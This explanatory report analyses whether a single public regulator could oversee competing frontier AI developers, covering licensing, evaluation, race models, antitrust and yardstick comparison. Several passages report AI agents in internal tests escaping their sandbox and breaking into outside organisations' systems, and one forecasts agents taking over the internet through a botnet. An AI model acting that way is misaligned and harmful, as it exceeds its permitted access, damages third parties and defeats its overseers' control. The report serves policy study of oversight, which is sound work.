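# Governing many competing AI developers under one oversight body

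## The developers, the regulators and the powers at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models available at the time. In December 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all of them American. Mistral AI in France and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also train large general-purpose models. These companies compete hard for the same customers, and each knows far more about its own models than any outsider does. Several governments now regulate parts of what they do. It remains an open question whether one public body could hold all of them to account, and with what powers.

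Events in the summer of 2026 made the question of how to oversee competing AI developers pressing. In July, an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test used an unknown flaw in network software to reach the open internet and then enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own through software tools. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems.

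A common regulator is one public body with authority over several competing developers. Other institutions do similar work. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which accountability requires a body that can observe conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences if the justification fails. A testing institute mainly observes. The UK's AI Security Institute examines frontier models before release, but developers give it access by agreement, and no one is obliged to act on a bad result. An auditor is usually a private firm that checks a company against a standard and reports its findings. It can refuse to sign off but cannot forbid a launch. An industry self-regulatory body can write rules and discipline its members, but the members run and fund it, and a developer that dislikes the rules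 can leave unless the law makes membership compulsory.

A common regulator differs from all of these in that its authority comes from law and covers rivals whether they like it or not. Four powers matter most:

- Licensing is the power to make an activity unlawful without the regulator's permission, and to refuse, limit or withdraw that permission.
- Evaluation is the power to examine a model or a developer, by tests, audit or continuous access.
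- Conditional autonomy is freedom from close oversight that the regulator grants a developer, and that the developer keeps only while it meets stated conditions.
- Closure is the power to compel a stop, temporary or permanent, to a model, an activity or a whole developer.

Registration requires a developer to notify the regulator of an activity. It is much weaker than licensing because the developer can go ahead without approval. The two are easy to confuse because both begin with the developer submitting a form.

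### Why the developers' own incentives may fall short

Not everyone thinks such a body is necessary. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, has also been the White House's lead official on AI since October. He argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. David Sacks, who held the AI role before him, supports the idea of a slowdown but told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to begin one, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). On this view, the companies have the means and the motive to behave well, and the courts can deal with any harms that still occur.

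A developer has some reason to keep its model from hacking strangers, because it could lose customers and end up in court. But these pressures only partly affect the developer.

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A developer that spends another week securing a test environment bears the full burden of the delay, but it considers possible harm to outsiders only to the extent that lawsuits, lost customers or bad press would hurt it too. Economists call such harm an externality, and it is a long-standing reason for regulation.

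Hidden information weakens the pressure further. If customers cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they cannot reward the more careful developer. Officials have the same difficulty. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In the textbook version of the problem, the firm has the information that others lack. Anthropic's three cases became known only because the company looked for them.

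Outsiders also cannot see much of a developer's conduct. Someone who knew exactly what a model could do still would not know how many people watched the test runs, or whether managers cut a safety review short to meet a launch date. A court can try to reconstruct these facts after an accident, but by then the decision is long past and most of the evidence is in the developer's own files.

The last difficulty is harm larger than the firm can pay for. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, in which a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. A firm with assets of 100 and a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000 creates an expected harm of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. But a court can take only what the firm has, so the firm's expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, one hundredth of the expected harm. In general,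 with assets *A*, harm *H* and probability *p*, the expected harm is *pH* and the firm's expected loss is *p* times the smaller of *A* and *H*.

Suppose that a precaution costing 10 would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth taking because it saves society 50 in expected harm, but it saves the firm only 0.5. A firm that considers only its own finances will therefore not take it. Making it clearer who is liable will not change this, because the firm does not have the money to pay for the full harm. Compulsory insurance can close part of the gap, but only up to the limit of the insurers' own capital.

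Some AI developers are very rich. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that 3% of the worldwide turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed 9 billion euros, which puts its total turnover above 300 billion. Alphabet could pay for a break-in like July's many times over, so Clayton's confidence in liability law is reasonable for ordinary harms. But the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what even Alphabet could pay, and smaller developers would reach the limit of their assets much sooner. Regulators worry most about catastrophic harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents and loss of control among the risks its rules address.

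The same arithmetic shows why the choice of power matters. A regulator can punish a firm for omitting a precaution before any disaster happens. Suppose the firm's yearly turnover is also 100 and the largest fine is 3% of it. Even if the regulator always catches the omission, a single fine of 3 plus an extra 0.5 in expected liability is less than the 10 the firm saved, though repeated fines would add up. If the regulator can instead refuse a licence or close the firm, all 100 is at stake, and the precaution becomes worth paying for once the chance of detection passes roughly one in ten. This calculation assumes that the regulator knows which precautions work and would carry out its threat, and neither assumption is safe.

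### Who holds which power

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Body | Licensing | Evaluation | Conditional autonomy | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, with the European Commission | No; developers must notify the most advanced models | Yes, including access to source code | In embryo: lighter scrutiny for companies that sign a code of practice | In part: can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal |
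| US federal government | No | Only by agreement with the developer | No | No power specific to frontier models |
| California | No | No state testing; transparency and incident reports, and a new scheme for validating auditors | No | No |
| New York | No; registration | No state testing; main duties begin on 1 January 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois | No | State law requires safety audits | No | No |
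| United Kingdom | No | Only by agreement with the developer | No | No |
| China | In part: filing before public launch | Yes, as part of the filing process | No | Yes, over services to the Chinese public |

No body holds all four powers over all the leading developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's guidance for providers, the Act's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. American developers that want European customers must therefore comply.

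The Commission's enforcement powers over these companies apply from 2 August 2026. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's published text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a Union-wide risk, or to judge compliance when the information it already has is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. *Article 93* of the same text lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

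Article 93 lets the European Commission request a recall, and fines under *Article 101* enforce that request. The text the Commission publishes allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or refusing access, but the official text sets a single ceiling for all these offences. A developer that ignores a recall request therefore faces a capped fine, which is the weak case in the arithmetic above. Article 93 also does not mention closing a developer or stopping a training run that has not yet produced anything for sale.

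Europe has no licence for frontier models either. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which is registration rather than licensing. On conditional autonomy, Christoph points to Commission guidelines under which companies that sign its code of practice can expect more trust, and those that don't can expect more requests for information. This treatment depends on signing the code and on what the company does to honour it, which is quite different from autonomy that depends on measured performance.

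The AI Office has used its powers gently so far. The European Commission says it turns first to technical dialogue with providers and uses its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and in early November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies within weeks, or in January if the decision slips, but the Commission has confirmed only the requests.

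It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the July case. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore think it does not cover a break-in during an internal test, while a Commission official says it can apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, the strongest regulator in the table has no authority over the stage at which the summer's accidents happened. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is also small, according to Christoph, who cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

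The United States, where most of the leading developers are, has chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could choose to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also specified that the section on the framework does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. In September, a coalition was still asking the administration to publish the resulting framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see it before writing its own legislation.

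The American states have gone further, mostly by requiring disclosure. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarizes the recent state laws as requiring transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. Duties like these give a state information and grounds to sue, but they do not let an official examine a model or stop one. China's internet regulator, by contrast, runs a filing system for generative AI services offered to the public and can have a service suspended, but this gives it no power over American developers that do not serve the Chinese market.

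### The White House accord

The American developers are therefore governed in large part by their own promises. Rost, who compares six governance arrangements, treats the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's preferred term for "artificial intelligence".) Accounts differ on who signed for OpenAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names co-founder Greg Brockman, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names chief executive Sam Altman.

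In the one-page document, each company commits to monitoring its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and to making sure the models do not hack into systems. A team inside the company checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that faults are fixed.

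Of the four powers, the accord provides only evaluation, and the company being evaluated arranges it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass, and an outsider would still not know which was safer. The reports go to the company's own board. In Bovens's terms, there is some observation and some justification, but nobody outside the company can impose consequences.

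The accord has some value. An auditor who finds a broken control may well get it fixed, and a board that has received a report will find it harder to plead ignorance later. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which is how an industry self-regulatory body might begin. Such meetings carry legal risk, as Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The accord's only statement on legislation is that turning these steps into law may make sense over time.

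Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due around the start of February 2027, a month into a Congress with a different majority.

### Congress after the November elections

Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, and the elections of 3 November changed who will decide whether it does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, many of whom campaigned on AI and data centres, will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

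Even with those large majorities, Democrats cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. The administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the Democrats' own divisions are a further obstacle, since they agree that guardrails are necessary but disagree about licensing, liability and taxation. Many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, according to the same analysis.

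The proposals differ considerably in how much power they would give a regulator. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Other Democrats would go as far as a federal charter for AI companies, similar to a bank charter, which would license the firm itself. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to creating a common regulator. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Several bills would also give a cabinet secretary emergency powers to stop a model.

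The most likely legislative vehicle may be the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reporting that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June and that has support in both parties. Lau and colleagues relay a report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. If the stronger bill loses his support, it will have less appeal to those four Republican senators, but a weaker bill may not satisfy the Democrats who have just won.

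Congress also has not settled who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said where he stands.

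Oversight can start before legislation passes. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Companies can decline for now, but from January the same committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

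## What changes when one regulator oversees competitors

The case for placing rival AI developers under one authority runs in five steps:

1. A developer that hurries puts people outside the company at risk.
2. Each developer gains by hurrying as long as its rivals do not slow down.
3. No developer can make the others slow down.
4. A public authority with power over all of them can.
5. That authority can see enough of what they do to enforce its rules.

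The conclusion needs all five, and each is open to objection.

### Does haste harm outsiders?

This claim concerns only the extra speed that a developer gains by skipping a precaution. It depends on whether that speed harms outsiders more than it helps them, so it could hold even if AI is hugely beneficial overall.

Delay can also do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. He still wants AI to advance more slowly, for two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is the July break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same faults but more ability could take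 over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That forecast comes from someone who sells the technology. As Amodei admits, the July incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, so the worry depends on what more capable agents might do.

It is also unclear how much a delay would improve safety. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a powerful system goes wrong. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but a regulator that slows every developer down on this basis is relying on a judgement rather than a measurement.

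### Does each developer gain from haste?

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The table lists their payoffs, with A's first. These payoffs exclude harm to outsiders.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 from care and 4 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 1 from care and 2 from speed. Speed is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 2, although both would get 3 if they were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses that name for the developers' situation.

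The 4 may be too high. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers also compete on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company is best able to improve others' practices when it leads, which speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best current practice is inadequate.

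Reputation also works only on conduct that outsiders can see. Still, a modest change in the payoffs would alter the problem. Suppose that being fast against a careful rival is worth 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers and staff punish it. A developer with a careful rival now prefers care, at 3 against 2.5. A developer with a fast rival still prefers speed, at 2 against 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, and what each developer believes about the other decides which one they reach. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *p*, then:

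- care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*;
- speed is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*.

A developer does better by being careful once its confidence *p* that its rival is careful is above two thirds. An inspector who raised each side's confidence from 50% to 90% would therefore get both to slow down without fining anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspector would achieve nothing, because a developer would do better by hurrying even if it were certain that its rival was careful.

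*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an Anthropic essay saying the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. In effect, Anthropic says it is playing the assurance game. Such a statement is easy to make while nobody can verify a slowdown. A single developer with different payoffs could also prevent a joint slowdown. If B still gets 4 from being fast alone, B will hurry whatever A does, and A's best reply is to hurry as well. A regulator that relied on verification alone would therefore have to judge every developer's motives correctly.

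*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first circulated in 2013, models a race between teams building AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The "enmity" *e* ranges from 0, for a team that does not mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

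When two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by a margin *d*, the leader will choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between them. If the leader chose a higher level, the team behind would do better to cut its own safety and overtake than to let the leader win. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises safety to 0.2. Close races between bitter rivals are therefore the most dangerous. Amodei describes the leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

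If a regulator requires both teams to keep safety at 0.5 or higher, the team behind can no longer go below that level to catch up. A leader that is 0.1 ahead can then set its safety level at 0.6 and still win, which reduces the chance of disaster from 90% to 40%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the more teams know about one another's capabilities, and about their own, the more safety they give up. A regulator that published a precise ranking of capabilities might therefore make the race more dangerous. A common regulator could collect the same information and keep it confidential.

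The Anh Han and colleagues are more cautious about regulation. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), they model a population of developers that copy successful strategies. When developers can reach supremacy quickly, those that ignore safety win at society's expense. But private and social interests conflict only under certain combinations of risk and timing, and in some long races more risk-taking would leave society better off. In a 2021 follow-up, they find that penalties can slow unsafe developers but can also suppress useful innovation, while rewards for safe conduct often avoid that problem.

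These results are all theoretical. Han and his co-authors used a model partly because data on the race were hard to get. The models show which facts a regulator would need to know, such as how close the race is and how long it will last, but do not supply them.

### Can developers restrain one another?

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that no single laboratory could risk easing off because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reports. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026).

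Anthropic had already acted on that belief. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the terms of the game, its promise to be careful, once unconditional, now applies only when the rival is well behind.

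Anthropic had staked much of its reputation on caution, so the change is good evidence that acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. But a company that wants to go fast also has a strong incentive to say that its rivals leave it no choice.

Developers slowed down on their own several times in 2026. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, after the July break-in, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" for such a close race. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A developer can evidently delay by several weeks on its own, but that is far short of the extra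 year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much rivalry shortens the wait a company will impose on itself.

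Developers could try to close that gap with a contract, but American competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Some are illegal "per se", meaning that courts will not consider any justification for them. An agreement between rivals to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

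Felstead examines the legal risk of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, large if they sign an agreement, and somewhere in between if they have separate contracts with a shared auditor. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

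A safety motive might not protect a restriction on competition from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to third parties, but to test this, a company's lawyers would have to recommend years of litigation with triple damages at stake.

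Competition officials think the companies exaggerate the problem. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says no exemption is necessary because the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views and helps reconcile them with the companies' view. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. So developers can probably warn one another about a flaw, but agreeing on when to train their next models would be a serious risk.

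Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Private lawsuits do not depend on his view, and one claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated a slowdown that may have harmed their paying subscribers (ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

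The White House accord has stayed on the safer side of this line. On 3 December the administration announced dates it had agreed with the signatories, including a 31 December deadline for hiring an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates all concern internal controls and audits, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

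A statute would remove most of the antitrust difficulty. Felstead argues that if the law required developers to stop at specified thresholds, their compliance would plainly not be a conspiracy. Each developer would answer to the regulator and would need no agreement with its rivals. An exemption would instead let the companies choose the pace among themselves, which competition law exists to prevent.

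### Can one authority bind them all?

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a regulator can change the outcome by penalising speed. If the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is *f*, speed is worth 4 − *f* against a careful rival and 2 − *f* against a fast one. Care is still worth 3 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, so it is better in both cases when *f* is above 1. With an expected penalty of 1.5, for example, speed is worth 2.5 or 0.5, and both developers choose care.

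Both then get 3 and neither pays a fine, so the regulated firms do better than the 2 they got from racing freely. This explains how developers can sincerely ask for regulation that restricts them. It also explains why The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes something like a cartel, since cartels also make their members better off by stopping them from competing. The developers' payoffs don't distinguish regulation from a cartel. The difference is whether outsiders become safer, which a regulator would have to show.

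Suppose the regulator has power over A but not over B. A still chooses care. B faces a careful rival and no penalty, so it chooses speed and gets 4 instead of 3. A gets 1, which is worse than it did with no regulator, and the fast developer is the one nobody supervises. Outsiders face one hasty developer instead of two, which may be an improvement, but if B pulls far ahead, the most capable models will come from the least careful company. A regulator with partial coverage can therefore expect the developers it oversees to lobby for repeal or to move.

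An American regulator would not cover Chinese developers, who could catch up while American ones slowed down. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. A slowdown that delayed American developers by more than that would lose them the lead, so he combines it with tighter controls on exports of AI chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares his plan with a formal model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Under some conditions in that model, the leader pauses while the developer behind sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, this ends when the trailing developer comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. A larger prize for winning also leaves less room for any agreement.

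Domestically, controlling access to chips may be a more promising approach. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, so a regulator could focus on perhaps five to ten developers. Belfield acknowledges that this assumes progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power. If developers found a way to train frontier models with less, or with chips scattered over many sites, some could escape oversight.

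Full coverage also carries a risk, because a bad decision by a single authority affects every developer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to list its shares when he proposed slowing everyone down. Both points are reasons to ask who would write the rules, though neither refutes the argument for full coverage.

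### Can the regulator see enough?

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the regulator catches one hasty developer in four, the fine must exceed 4, the largest prize in the game, for the expected penalty to exceed 1. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 10. A legal cap on fines, like Europe's, limits how far a regulator can make up for poor detection by raising them.

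The speed of AI development is hard to detect from outside a company. The New Indian Express compares this with nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company would see more, but would still have to judge whether what they saw was good enough.

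A regulator that oversees several rivals can judge each one's performance against the others'. Suppose three developers discover the same kind of serious flaw in their models and take 10, 12 and 30 days to fix it. A regulator that supervised only the slowest would not know whether 30 days was reasonable. The company would say the flaw was difficult, and the regulator could not easily contradict it. A regulator that supervised all three would know that the other two fixed theirs in less than half the time.

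A regulator that oversees several developers can compare how long they take to fix the same flaw, which economists call yardstick comparison. If three developers take 10, 12 and 30 days, each time combines the difficulty of the flaw with the slowness of the developer, and the regulator cannot observe the two separately. Comparing the times removes the effect of difficulty because it is the same for all three. If the flaw had been 20 days harder, the times would have been 30, 32 and 50, and the third developer would still have been 20 days behind the first. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that comparing people's results helps an observer judge their effort only if they share some source of luck or difficulty.

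Andrei Shleifer turned the idea into a rule for regulators in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He considered local monopolies whose prices the state controls, and proposed to base each firm's price on the costs of the other firms. A firm could then not raise its own price by being wasteful, and it would keep whatever it saved. The same rule here would give each developer a target equal to the average of the other two:

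| Developer's fix time | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 21 days | 11 days early |
| 12 days | 20 days | 8 days early |
| 30 days | 11 days | 19 days late |

No developer can loosen its own target by working slowly. But the slow developer has loosened the targets of the other two, so a regulator might prefer to base targets on the fastest or middle time.

The method fails if everyone is equally slow. If all three developers take 30 days to make a fix, every target is 30 days and every developer meets it, even though 10 days may have been possible. The figures would look the same if the three had agreed to go slowly. Shleifer recognised that collusion would defeat his rule, and the risk is real in an industry whose leading companies now meet regularly to set common standards. They could settle on a comfortable pace without a written agreement. To notice that the whole group is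 slow, the regulator would need a standard from outside it, such as its own engineers' estimate of how long a fix should take.

Comparisons can also mislead because companies differ. The slowest developer, for example, may have had ten times as many products to repair. Shleifer proposed correcting statistically for differences the regulator can observe, which works for hundreds of hospitals but not for half a dozen frontier developers. He also stressed that the regulator must be willing to let a firm that falls behind go bankrupt, since firms will ignore a target the regulator relaxes whenever one of them complains.

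Ranking developers against one another also discourages them from sharing fixes, because a developer that keeps a fix to itself looks better than rivals that are slower to find one. A regulator would have to require developers to share urgent fixes, or give them credit for doing so.

### Failures that developers share

A regulator can compare developers to find one that differs from the rest, but comparison won't reveal a weakness they all share. A common regulator could also look for these shared weaknesses.

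Suppose each of three developers has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they all depend on the same flawed component, the chance is 1%, ten thousand times higher. An inspector who looked at only one developer would report a 1% risk in either case, and only someone who could see all three would notice the difference. The difference also matters to customers, who can't switch to another supplier if every supplier has failed.

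In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) compares AI oversight with bank regulation before 2008, when regulators checked banks one by one and missed the risks building up across all of them. He gives the example of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which may work on similar agents from several companies before any of them has finished its own review. Over the summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models break into outside systems during tests, which suggests that other failures may also recur across companies. Amodei says every frontier developer should act as if the July incident had happened to it. Two companies are too few to show how closely such failures are linked, but both were running similar kinds of tests.

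Mehta proposes a public clearinghouse that would receive reports from all developers and pass them to specialist groups with plans prepared in advance. He also proposes safety "buffers", similar to the capital that banks must hold against losses. The size of a buffer would depend partly on a model's "effective compute-at-risk". This is the computing power used in training multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many systems it can reach. A model with a computing score of 100, an independence factor of 0.8 and a reach factor of 0.05 would score 4. If access to more systems raised its reach factor to 0.5, it would score 40.

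OpenAI's July agents show the weak point of this formula. A model in a sealed test environment has a reach near zero, so the formula rates it as almost harmless until it gets out. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for the most capable models.

The most distinctive part of Mehta's plan would tighten requirements for all the leading developers when capabilities are advancing unusually fast across the group, just as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom. This would slow developers down when competition was most intense, without putting any one of them at a disadvantage. A regulator with authority over a single company could not do this. The plan is still only a design. Mehta presents some of his numerical weights as placeholders, suggests starting with a voluntary pilot, and notes that neither of the two American agencies he has in mind has the power to demand the reports.

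A common regulator could also make shared failures more likely. If every developer has to pass the same test, they will all prepare for that test, and whatever it misses will go unnoticed everywhere. If they all install the one kind of safeguard the regulator approves, a single flaw will expose them all. More variety would reduce this risk but make yardstick comparison harder, because it works best when developers face the same conditions. A regulator could ease this conflict by measuring incidents and fix times the same way for everyone while letting developers protect their models by different methods.

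## Licensing developers and models

A fine comes after a developer has broken a rule, while a licence makes the developer satisfy the regulator before it acts.

### Kinds of permission

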